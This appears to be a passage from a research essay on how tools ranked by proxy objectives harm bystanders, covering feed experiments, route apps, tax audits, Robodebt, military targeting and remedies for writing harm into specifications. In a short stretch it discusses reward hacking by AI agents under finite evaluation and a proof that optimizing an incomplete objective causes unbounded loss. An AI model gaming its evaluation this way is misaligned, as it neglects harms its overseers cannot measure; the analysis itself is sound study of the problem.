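In a larger and longer trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feeds could do better. It assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another did the same but also moved down insults and outrage. The other three brought in, respectively, news from 95 credible sources, political posts that defied stereotypes, and posts that supporters of both parties would probably find worthwhile.

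Averaged over the five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly toward their own. Support for political violence and empathy for the other side didn't measurably change. The effects were small, although the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

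With a less polarizing feed, people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. So X, at least, could have made its feed less polarizing without reducing the time people spent there.

Users did report slightly worse experiences overall. The feed with added news reduced polarization as much as any of the five, but it was also among the least pleasant. The feed that promoted constructive posts and pushed down insults reduced polarization by nearly as much, with no clear loss to the user. It seems the better choice, although the trial was too small to distinguish the two with confidence.

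*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied X's own ranking in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, randomly assigned. Neither feed changed affective polarization, but users who were moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted toward conservative positions. For example, 25.2% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

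Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. Another possibility is that the 24% of users who had chosen the chronological feed respond differently from everyone else.

### Why the 2020 election studies found no effect

The best-known evidence against blaming algorithms for polarization comes from experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 American election. The change had no significant effect on affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. In a related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not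 polarizing*, researchers showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from people and pages that shared their politics. None of the eight attitude measures changed.

Both experiments were part of a collaboration with Meta, which owns the two platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's outside observer, who found the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the period, so the algorithm in the comparison may have been less harmful than usual.

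Even taken at face value, these results are compatible with the finding that hostile posts make people more hostile. On Facebook, a chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but also increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources, and these effects may have canceled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to do harm.

Their participants also saw far more politics. About 32% of the posts they viewed on X were political, and the researchers screened out people who saw hardly any. On Facebook in 2020, links to political news were only 3.9% of what American adults saw, according to Iyer. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but a change in ranking has far fewer political posts to move if most of the feed is family photos.

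The timing of the questions also matters. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt just after reading a tweet, while the Facebook studies asked about general attitudes weeks or months later. An internal Facebook study had already found that large ranking changes didn't affect broad measures of well-being, as Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* reports. It suggested asking people about specific experiences instead.

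An algorithm's effects may also persist after it is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues offer their finding about followed accounts as one explanation for the null result at Meta. Another is that a few thousand people on a chronological feed still read posts by friends and politicians who tailor what they write to the algorithm. An experiment that changes only some people's feeds can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's and authors adapted.

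However, these explanations don't justify the strongest claims about algorithms, because Gauthier and colleagues found no rise in affective polarization even when they switched the algorithm on. Twitter's ranking in 2023 favored hostile political posts, and removing such posts makes people feel slightly warmer toward their opponents. But nobody has shown that ranking by engagement, compared with a chronological feed, makes partisans dislike each other more in the long run.

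### A shortcut through town

The bystanders affected by route-planning apps are much easier to identify, because they live along the route. Leonia, New Jersey, is a small town near a bridge into New York City. According to Kulynych and colleagues, as the navigation app Waze became popular, it sent more and more drivers through Leonia whenever the highway was busy, and the town's streets filled up at rush hour. Lieusaint in France and Fremont in California reported similar problems.

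Engagement is a questionable measure of what readers want from a feed, but most drivers want something close to the shortest travel time. A route-planning app that finds a way through Leonia that is four minutes faster therefore works as intended for the driver, and its calculation omits only the harm to other people.

Some of those people are other drivers. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) points out that a driver who joins a busy road delays each of the others by only a few seconds, but the seconds add up across the queue. A driver will gladly change routes to save a minute even if this delays everyone else by an hour in total.

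### Pigou's two roads

The standard illustration goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Drivers choose between two roads to the same place. The first is wide and always takes an hour. The second is narrow and takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if they all do.

Each driver will pick the second road, because it is never slower than the first and is faster unless everyone is on it. So everyone uses it, and everyone takes an hour. If a planner divided them instead, the average time would be

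x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

The average travel time is lowest at x = ½, where it equals 0.75 hours. Half the drivers still take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes, so nobody is worse off than when they all chose for themselves.

This is because each driver who joins the narrow road slows the others on it. When a share x of drivers is already there, a newcomer spends x hours driving and adds x hours to everyone else's trips combined. At x = ½ these add up to an hour, the same as on the wide road. Beyond that point, each extra driver adds more than an hour to the group's total driving time but spends only half of that time on the road themselves.

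An app can cause the bad outcome by informing people. Suppose at first only half the drivers know about the narrow road, so the average trip takes 0.75 hours. Then an app shows it to the rest. The first to switch save almost half an hour, so the advice is good when they get it. But the narrow road fills until it also takes an hour. The drivers who already knew the shortcut lose 30 minutes a trip, and the newcomers gain nothing.

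Even the planner's answer leaves out the residents. Suppose the narrow road runs past houses, and the noise, fumes and danger from each driver who uses it harm the people there by the equivalent of half an hour.

| Share of drivers on the narrow road | Average driving time (hours) | Harm to residents per driver in the whole group (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
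| 25% | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The best share of drivers on the narrow road is now 25%. The even split, which was ideal for drivers, is no better overall than closing the narrow road to them. If the harm were an hour per driver, nobody should use that road. A traffic engineer who cut the average journey from 1 hour to 0.75 hours could honestly report a large success without having asked anyone on the street how it affected them.

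### What simulations and towns have tried

Real road networks are more complicated, and most research on them relies on models and simulations. These commonly treat app users as drivers who minimize their own travel time. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) cites several that link widespread app use to less efficient traffic overall. Their usual measure of inefficiency is the "price of anarchy", which is the total travel time when drivers choose their own routes divided by the lowest possible total. In Pigou's example it is 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33.

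*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes METIS, a program that offers drivers a variety of routes instead of sending them all the same way. In simulations of Florence, Rome and Milan, METIS used more of the road network, distributed traffic more evenly and cut carbon dioxide emissions considerably. That is good for drivers and the climate, but some of the additional roads may be quiet streets whose residents preferred traffic to be concentrated elsewhere.

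The survey also covers simulations of routes chosen for qualities other than speed. Although routes with few intersections and turns are meant to be easy to follow, they put more traffic on highways, which would presumably spare side streets. Routes that avoid areas with many accidents or crimes send traffic through other neighborhoods.

Leonia tried a blunter measure, briefly closing its streets to drivers from elsewhere, but the closure was ruled illegal. Kulynych and colleagues then simulated a gentler approach, one of several tools that would let affected people resist. In it, a town slows selected streets with speed bumps, stop signs or lower limits until the shortcut no longer saves time. They assumed that Waze diverts drivers whenever the route through town is faster than the highway. In their model of Leonia, that happens once highway traffic drops below about 31 miles an hour. If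 the town could make any street take up to 25% longer, it could keep the cars away until the highway slowed to 26 miles an hour. With increases of up to 75%, it could keep them away until the highway slowed to 19.

In Lieusaint, increases of up to 75% moved the threshold from 16 miles an hour to about 10. In both towns, the protection would fail in the worst jams, when the most drivers are looking for another route. It would also slow the residents' own trips, and some of the diverted cars might end up in the next town.

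App makers could in principle account for harm to residents when choosing routes. Kulynych and colleagues doubt that Waze could afford to learn the peculiarities of every street, or that it could control the combined effect of several competing apps. Waze also has a commercial reason not to try very hard, because keeping users off back streets could drive them to a less restrictive competitor.

It is hard to say how much of the traffic in these towns the apps caused. Residents' complaints are good evidence that they noticed more cars, but commuters looked for shortcuts long before they had smartphones, and traffic can grow for other reasons. Counting cars before and after an app became popular wouldn't show how many the app had sent there without records of which drivers were following its directions.

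### Willing users and scattered harm

People targeted by an enforcement agency's tool have a reason to object, whereas drivers and readers have asked for the recommendations they get and can ignore them. Greater accuracy can add to the harm, because an app that gets better at finding shortcuts will send drivers down more residential streets.

The harm is also spread across many people. Suppose an app sends 600 cars a day through a neighborhood and saves each driver three minutes, or 30 hours in total. If each of 400 households loses the equivalent of six minutes, the neighborhood loses 40 hours, more than the drivers gain. The farmworker arrested in Oregon hired a lawyer, but most people would not do that over six minutes a day. Leonia could act because its government could add up residents' losses. Voters misrepresented by a popular post usually have no such body to act for them, and each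 may lose only a little of other people's goodwill.

Feeds can also concentrate harm on one person, for example by showing thousands of strangers a post that attacks that person by name. The experimental results are averages over all readers, which such a case would barely change.

Some of the scattered harm evens out, since people who live along a busy shortcut may use the same app to cut through someone else's town. But people who don't drive get the traffic without the faster trips, and people who stay off social media can still be the subject of its posts.

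## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares nine of the cases. The real objective is the one each institution states, whether or not it is sincere.

| Case | Real objective | What the tool ranked by | What made the easy option easy | Who bore the harm | Did the institution record the harm? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax audits | Collect the right amount of tax | Likely errors in claiming credits | Examiners check by letter | Eligible families whose refunds were frozen or lost | Hardly; silence counted as an error | Strong, thanks to random audits |
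| PredPol | Less crime | Expected number of recorded incidents | Police already had many records there | Residents stopped or watched without cause | Arrests only | Good on forecasts, weak on harm |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | Correct payments for everyone | Chance that an investigator finds a violation | Paperwork mistakes are probably easier to find than hidden fraud | People investigated and cleared | Only as "no fraud" | Good on the model, thin on its effects |
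| Robodebt | Recover real overpayments | Mismatch between averaged and reported income | Recipients had to find the proof | People with false debts, and their families | No; false debts counted as savings | Very strong |
| ELITE in Oregon | Find high-value targets | Likely addresses, shown on a map | Many people at one site | Lawful residents, passengers, families | Unreliably | Strong on the arrests, weak on the app's role |
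| Lavender | Defeat armed groups | Likelihood of being a militant | Men go home at night | Families and misidentified men | Often not | Six unnamed officers, whom the army disputes |
| Maven and the Minab school | Hit military targets | Unknown | Buildings don't move | Pupils and teachers | The Pentagon's findings are unpublished | Strong on the deaths, weak on the software's role |
| Social media feeds | Keep readers coming back | Predicted reactions | Some posts readily provoke a reply | People whom posts attack | Hardly | Good on readers, almost none on bystanders |
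| Route-planning apps | Fast trips | Travel time | Side streets are open to everyone | Residents along the shortcut | No | Mostly models and complaints |

The evidence is best where outsiders could check the institution's work. Random audits made this possible for taxes. Elzayn and colleagues found racial gaps similar to the 2014 gap in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018. For Robodebt, a Royal Commission could compel officials to hand over documents. Nobody has had comparable access to the military cases.

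### Where the preference for ease comes from

Nobody has shown that any of these tools divides the chance of a hit by the effort required, as the formula p(a)/c(a) does. The preference for easy cases usually has another source. At the IRS, managers decide how many cheap audits by mail to run before the software picks the returns. Rotterdam's model probably got the preference from its training data, which contained only the violations that investigators had managed to find. In Gaza, it reportedly came from a separate tool that alerted the army when the men Lavender had marked got home. In Oregon, the officers may have picked out the crowded sites on the map themselves.

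Someone who read only the software's code would miss most of this.

### What goes on file

Institutions record their effort and their hits because they need these records to plan their work and defend their budgets. Elzayn and colleagues could estimate the cost of an IRS audit because examiners log the time they spend on each case. The estimates of the taxpayer's time come from separate research.

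Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, note that data often covers whatever is easy to capture. Waze, for example, had no explicit way to collect input from non-users affected by its routes. To get Waze to send drivers elsewhere, some residents had to act as users and report road closures and heavy traffic on their own streets.

People who are easy to act on also tend to be less able to object. Elzayn and colleagues warn that if the IRS considered the cost of each audit, it might avoid the taxpayers most likely to contest one, which could be unfair. In the ranking model, a good lawyer raises c(a), the effort of pursuing a case. An agency that ranks cases by c(a) will therefore shift toward people without lawyers and hear fewer objections.

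Forcing an institution to keep records doesn't always help. ICE undercounted its warrantless arrests in Oregon even under a court order to report them, and OPB reports that one form listed an Oregon arrest as having happened in California.

Amsterdam did count the harm, and it abandoned its welfare model soon after finding that the wrong flags were unevenly distributed. But the hit rate hadn't improved either, so the harm may not have been the deciding reason.

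### Paying for what can be counted

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents economists' standard account of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. It introduces the problem with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. This might make teachers work harder, but they might also neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests don't cover.

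Suppose a worker spends t₁ hours on a task the employer can count and t₂ hours on one it can't. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of b for each hour's worth of counted work. If the strain of working depends only on the total number of hours, the worker will choose t₁ and t₂ to maximize

bt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the cost of the effort to the worker. Moving an hour from the uncounted task to the counted one leaves C unchanged and earns b, so any bonus at all draws every hour into the counted task. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either and will divide the time as the employer asks. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage.)

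A hypothetical benefits investigator works 40 hours a week. Closing a case takes an hour, and calling the family first to hear its side takes another. Each closed case is worth $200 to the public, but closing one without a call does $300 of harm on average, because some families lose money they were entitled to. On a fixed wage, the investigator makes the calls, closes 20 cases and does $4,000 of good. If the department starts paying a bonus for each case, the investigator skips the calls, works five extra hours and closes 45 cases. The department's output more than doubles, but the public loses $4,500 a week.

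A more accurate count of closed cases wouldn't fix this. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when the uncounted task is essential, the best contract may include no bonus even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly. They think this is why people who hire a builder to remodel their home rarely pay extra for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder in a hurry would neglect both. Commercial buyers can more easily specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

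They also show that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The Pentagon had a similar arrangement in its civilian protection center before it cut most of the center's staff.

The incentive in these cases is often a manager's approval or next year's budget instead of a cash bonus. People also care somewhat about the uncounted task, and few examiners would completely ignore a family's distress. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for such mixed motives when they apply the model to AI agents. An agent gives a quality that its evaluation covers a weight of

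λr + (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the quality really matters, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. A quality that the evaluation doesn't cover has a weight of only (1 − λ)w. If λ is 0.8 and w is 1 for two qualities, a covered quality with an r of 1 has a weight of 1 and an uncovered one has a weight of 0.2. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts too little effort into the uncovered qualities, although the shortfall may be slight if λ is small.

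A simple ranking formula behaves like an agent with λ equal to 1 because it gives no weight to factors it leaves out. An official might at least hesitate before ignoring those factors.

Wang and Huang also assume that many pairs of tools produce a new property that checking each tool separately would miss. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so an evaluator who tries to check every pair quickly falls behind. The officers' account of Gaza provides an example with two tools. Checking whether Lavender had identified the right men could not reveal the danger of combining it with a tool that detected when they came home.

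A faulty objective isn't the only possible cause of the harm in these cases, though. Four other explanations each fit some of them better.

### Biased data

Oakland's skewed drug records and the faulty travel data behind Britain's child benefit checks explain those two cases better than a faulty objective does.

We can distinguish this cause from a faulty objective by asking whether the tool would still do the same harm if it had perfect data and the same objective. In Oakland, forecasts based on actual drug use would have spread patrols fairly evenly over the city. With perfect data, the British tax authority would have suspended payments to far fewer eligible families.

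In the tax case, by contrast, more than half of the racial gap among claimants would remain even with perfect data on overclaimed credits, but a different objective would reverse the gap. Bad predictions may account for some of the part that perfect data would remove, since Elzayn and colleagues found that errors in the IRS's risk score for wrongly claimed children differ by race.

Robodebt is harder to classify because the annual figures it used could be accurate. The problem was missing data, which the department did without because the annual figures were easier to get.

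### A deliberate policy choice

Some of the harm came from rules that officials chose knowingly. If the Israeli officers are right, the limits on civilian deaths are the clearest example. Another is the Dutch rule that let the authorities reclaim a family's whole childcare benefit over a small mistake.

Policy is the hardest of these explanations to separate from a faulty objective, because somebody has to choose the objective. Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the racial gap to a "policy decision" about which errors to pursue. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that writing down any objective involves value judgments. But they also observe that designers sometimes choose a measure of a model's errors simply because it is easy to compute with. Designers who do this haven't planned the consequences, though they could have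 considered them.

A deliberate policy should leave evidence of a decision by someone who knew about the harm, and officials should also carry it out without the tool. Dutch officials, for instance, singled out Ghanaian applicants by hand. In Oregon, according to Biometric Update, Kasubhai wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they thought farmworkers lived. Agents there stopped at least one van of farmworkers with no known help from the app. In Gaza, the policy's effect is harder to separate from the tool's, because the army loosened its rules on bombing homes and expanded its use of Lavender at about the same time.

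### Targets set by managers

The arrests in Oregon fit this explanation best, given the verbal order to aim for eight a day. But a daily target and a map of crowded sites both encourage arrests in the same places, so the arrests alone can't show which mattered more.

A team's behavior after its eighth arrest would be more revealing. Officers should become choosier or stop for the day if the target was driving their choices, but keep going to crowded sites if the map was. ICE could also drop the target for some teams while letting them keep the map.

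Officers said the army lowered its cutoff score in Gaza on some days when it had too few names. A fault in the scoring wouldn't get worse because names were short that day, so pressure to produce more names probably explains those strikes.

A daily target is itself a proxy objective, given to people instead of software. Taking away the app would leave it in place.

### Hurried human approval

Careless review mainly explains harm to people a tool misidentifies. It fits the case of the men Lavender mistook for militants, and possibly that of the Minab school, if someone accepted Maven's recommendation without rechecking the building.

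An institution could test this by giving reviewers enough time, the underlying evidence and the authority to reject cases, then counting how many they reject. Copenhagen, for example, drops most of the benefit cases its software flags.

A careful IRS examiner would probably approve audits of most of the returns the software picks, because most seem to contain real errors. A careful targeting officer would likewise confirm a correctly identified militant as a target, even with his children at home. If good reviewers approve such cases, the problem is what the institution told them to check.

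### Accident or intention

Overdorf and colleagues argue that a company may want the objective that causes harm, and they complain that AI safety experts typically treat such harm as an accident caused by a "wrong" objective or poor data. They cite a lawsuit accusing Facebook of overstating video viewing times by as much as 900% to earn more from advertising. They suggest that a company in that position can try to escape responsibility by blaming a machine learning accident.

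In *POTs*, Kulynych and colleagues make a related argument using ideas from requirements engineering, which studies what systems are supposed to achieve. Engineers may write a program that doesn't meet its specification, or a specification that doesn't achieve the intended result. But the intended result can itself be harmful, and then even perfect engineering won't prevent the harm. A face recognition system used for surveillance could be equally accurate for every skin color and still take away the whole population's privacy. A company may also profit from shifting harm onto other people, and Kulynych and colleagues expect more harm in that case than when the company lacks information.

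This criticism is right about some of the cases. Australian officials had legal warnings and the results of a pilot before they launched Robodebt, so it was hardly an accident.

One rough sign of intent is how an institution responds when someone points out the harm and a way to reduce it. The British tax authority agreed to give families a month's notice, and the IRS division responsible for most audits of EITC claimants more than halved those audits in a year. But PredPol declined to adopt a method that would have made its patrols less unequal, and ICE kept making warrantless arrests after a judge restricted them. The sign isn't conclusive, since an institution may also retreat from a deliberate policy once it becomes embarrassing.

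A stated objective is useful even if it is insincere, because outsiders can compare it with what the institution does. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) makes this comparison for ELITE. The Department of Homeland Security describes the app as a source of "normalized address data" that isn't supposed to be a "principal basis" for legally significant decisions. That description keeps ELITE out of the category of "high impact" AI, which faces stricter oversight. Yet the officer known as JB testified about using the map to choose where to go, according to a transcript that 404 Media bought. Outsiders can see that these accounts conflict without knowing what anyone at the department intended.

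Outsiders lose this advantage if an institution states its objective vaguely or redefines it to match the tool's results. If the government says that every deportable person is a proper target, many of the arrests that looked like mistakes count as successes. Critics then have to argue that the objective itself is wrong, and better measurement can't settle that argument.

### Cases at the edge of the pattern

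An audited taxpayer who did make a mistake is a proper target, so the harm to that person doesn't count toward h(a), the harm to bystanders. But suppose a family overclaimed $200, never saw the IRS's letter and lost a credit of $5,000. The IRS had good reason to recover only the $200, so it makes sense to treat the family as a target for that amount and as a bystander for the other $4,800. The same goes for Dutch parents who had to repay a whole benefit.

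The children killed in Minab were bystanders, but planners seem to have picked the school because of bad intelligence rather than because it was easy to hit. The strike would fit the pattern better if the Pentagon's files showed that planners had passed over more valuable targets because this building's coordinates were already on a list.

A feed that its users like is also an exception, but for a different reason. If the company only wants readers to come back, the proxy objective serves that goal, and an outsider can expose little gap between the two. The harm to people the posts attack is then an ordinary externality.

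## Writing harm to bystanders into a specification

A specification states, in words or code, what a system should pursue, avoid and penalize. If a decision aid's specification doesn't mention harm to bystanders, the tool will select an option that scores slightly better no matter how much it harms them.

### Why an omitted cost grows

Suppose an agency starts with the cases that hurt bystanders least, so recovering more money means taking on cases that hurt them more. Suppose also that recovering x million dollars does x²/20 million dollars of harm to bystanders.

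| Money recovered | Harm to bystanders | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1.25 million | $3.75 million |
| $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | $0 |
| $40 million | $80 million | −$40 million |

A tool that counts only the money recovered will keep moving down the table, because its score rises with each row. It does some good until it has recovered $10 million and makes things worse after that.

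In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. They describe the world by L attributes that someone cares about, and give a system an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so past some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. In the agency's case, the attributes are the money recovered and the welfare of bystanders, and the objective includes only the money.

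The theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, the possible states with at least a given utility form a compact set. For any level of utility, however low, a system that optimizes the incomplete objective for long enough will end up below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designer omits and however the system optimizes.

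The damage from leaving bystanders out of a specification depends heavily on how much harm they can suffer. If that harm could never exceed $5 million, the agency's tool would stop at $10 million recovered, which is also the best outcome. If it could reach $80 million, the tool would continue until the public had lost $40 million. A shortage of staff often limits harm unintentionally, and automation can remove that limit, as it did when Robodebt multiplied the number of reviews.

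The theorem is about losses to the principal, which for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell means the user, designer or company that the system works for. An agency that doesn't care about bystanders loses nothing, by its own standards, when they suffer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that the principal could instead be a person the system affects. The theorem then also covers losses to bystanders, although they don't write the objective.

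One solution is to keep changing the objective. In the example, recovering one more dollar does 50 cents of harm when the total is $5 million, a dollar of harm at $10 million and two dollars at $20 million. A supervisor who checked regularly could let the tool recover up to $10 million and then stop it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of updating brings steady improvement if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often someone checks. Their proof also requires that the system lower an omitted attribute only when doing so raises its score. Without that assumption, the best guarantee comes from switching the system off immediately. The supervisor must also be able to see the harm, and most of the institutions in these cases hardly recorded it.

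### Predicting the right thing

Sometimes the remedy is to change what the tool predicts. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, tested this on the software that ranks American patients for extra care by their expected medical costs. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients scoring in the top 3% for extra care and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

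The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

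The researchers then trained three models that differed only in their label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
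| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients at the top of the list. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness of Black patients compared with white patients at the same score by 84%.

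Doctors corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that this share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

Even a better label can still make patients who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are, because a chronic condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to this case to study which information a model should use when its label is a proxy. More information isn't always better. For example, the distance to the nearest hospital might help a model predict spending, but it would also lower the scores of sick people who live far away.

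Choosing between labels may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the same three labels and finds that it can identify the least biased one from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. But AEquity can only compare outcomes that someone has recorded.

A new label also does little to protect bystanders. The patients the old ranking missed were the people the program was meant to help, so the new label improved the tool's estimate of v(a), the value of a hit. Similarly, an audit model retrained to find more unpaid tax still doesn't account for harm to children who depend on a refund.

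### Putting a price on harm

An institution can instead subtract the harm from a tool's score, as the ranking model does with h(a). Nokhiz and colleagues write this as a cost to minimize:

f(x) + γE⁻(x) − δE⁺(x)

Here f(x) is how badly decision x serves the institution's own goals, E⁻ is the harm to outsiders and E⁺ is any benefit to them. The weights γ and δ set how much the harm and the benefit count. A government can get a similar effect by taxing the harm.

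The penalty needs an estimate of the harm and a weight for it, and either may be too low. If the agency that recovers money counts only a fraction k of the true harm, it will maximize x − kx²/20 and stop at 10/k million dollars.

| Share of the harm counted | Money recovered | Actual harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 90% | $11.1 million | $6.2 million | $4.9 million |
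| 50% | $20 million | $20 million | $0 |
| 25% | $40 million | $80 million | −$40 million |

The table shows that two seemingly conflicting results both hold here. Kulynych and colleagues found that small errors in estimating the public's interest cause little loss, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that leaving something out can cause unlimited loss. In the table, the loss is tiny when k is close to 1 and grows without limit as k approaches 0. A rough penalty can therefore be far better than none, but one that misses half the harm eliminates the whole benefit.

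Some harms are hard to foresee, let alone quantify. Nokhiz and colleagues imagine a company that shortens the wait at the water cooler by giving employees time slots. Colleagues no longer chat there, so they collaborate less. Few managers would have put a value on those chats beforehand. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights as harm comes to light, which is sensible but depends on someone reporting the harm.

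Adding up harm also hides who bears it. In the example, $5 million of harm could mean $100 for each of 50,000 households or $100,000 for each of 50. The formula treats these as equally bad, and most people wouldn't. An agency could give extra weight to severe losses, but it would then have to decide how much.

### Setting a limit

A limit forbids harm above a certain level, so the specification doesn't have to weigh that harm against benefits. Limits suit harms that an institution shouldn't be able to inflict in exchange for money or convenience. The probable cause requirement works this way, since an officer can't make up for a baseless arrest by making several justified ones.

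A limit on harm has no effect on choices that stay within it, as with the reported limits on civilian deaths in Gaza. Laufer and colleagues observe that the best solution to an optimization problem tends to "bump up against" its constraints. A developer who must include some rent-stabilized apartments in a new building will typically include the minimum. If the agency in the example is allowed to cause up to $20 million in harm, it will cause the full $20 million and produce no net benefit.

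It also matters which goal a specification optimizes and which it treats as a limit. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways of running a city's transport. A private company might maximize profit while providing a required level of access to poor neighborhoods, whereas a public agency might maximize access within a budget. Both consider money and access, but they can serve those neighborhoods very differently.

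The choice between these rules determines whether the agency or bystanders get all the benefit when technology improves. Suppose better data halves the harm from recovering any given amount of money. An agency told to maximize recoveries with a $20 million limit on harm will recover about $28 million instead of $20 million, and bystanders will suffer as much as before. If the agency is told to recover $20 million with as little harm as possible, the harm will fall to $10 million.

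Minimizing harm works only if the required result is reasonable. If the agency must recover $40 million, it will do a great deal of damage even if it tries to minimize it. With no required result, it would do nothing, because doing nothing causes the least harm.

A limit on each action also doesn't restrict the number of actions, as a cap on total harm would. Nokhiz and colleagues mention cap-and-trade schemes, in which permit holders can sell the permits they don't need. Trading makes sense for carbon dioxide, which does the same damage wherever it comes from. But if police districts could trade permits for mistaken searches, one district could buy up the permits and concentrate the searches on its own residents.

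### Penalizing side effects in general

All these remedies require someone to know in advance which harms to look for. Around 2017, AI safety researchers began searching for a penalty that would cover harms nobody had listed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* describes a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare the likely future of the world with its likely future had the AI system never existed, and to penalize large differences.

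Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes the idea more precise. Let R(s) be how easily the system can now reach a state s of the world, and R₀(s) how easily it could have reached s if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average, over all states, of

max(0, R₀(s) − R(s))

If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box, it receives a penalty because it can never again reach any state with an intact vase. The designer doesn't have to specify that vases matter. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed soon afterward, considers a set of other goals instead of states. It penalizes an action for changing how well the system could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing.

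Researchers tested these measures mainly in small simulated worlds, and the measures would suit most decision aids poorly. A tool that ranks benefit claims doesn't model the claimant's children, so it can't calculate what happens to them. Both measures also depend on what the system itself can still do. If a tax agency freezes a family's refund, the agency can still release the money later, so the penalty is close to zero even if the family has lost its home.

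Many decision aids are also meant to have an effect, and a penalty on change alone can't distinguish arresting a dangerous person from arresting the wrong one, because both change the world equally. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system does no hidden damage if it keeps constant everything its objective doesn't mention. But every recovery the agency makes does some harm, so this rule would stop all of them.

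Developers of language models now often state the same aim in words. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models, says a model working on its own should fill in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects." A model following this instruction doesn't need a list of every possible state, but it has to judge which side effects matter.

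### Value judgments in the formula

Whichever remedy an institution chooses, its formula will contain value judgments that an outsider may not notice. Laufer and colleagues point out that even the list of options is a value judgment, because an optimization compares only the options someone has given it. A model that ranks welfare recipients for investigation can't select a simpler form instead, even if that would prevent more mistakes than any investigation, and adding a penalty for harm wouldn't change this.

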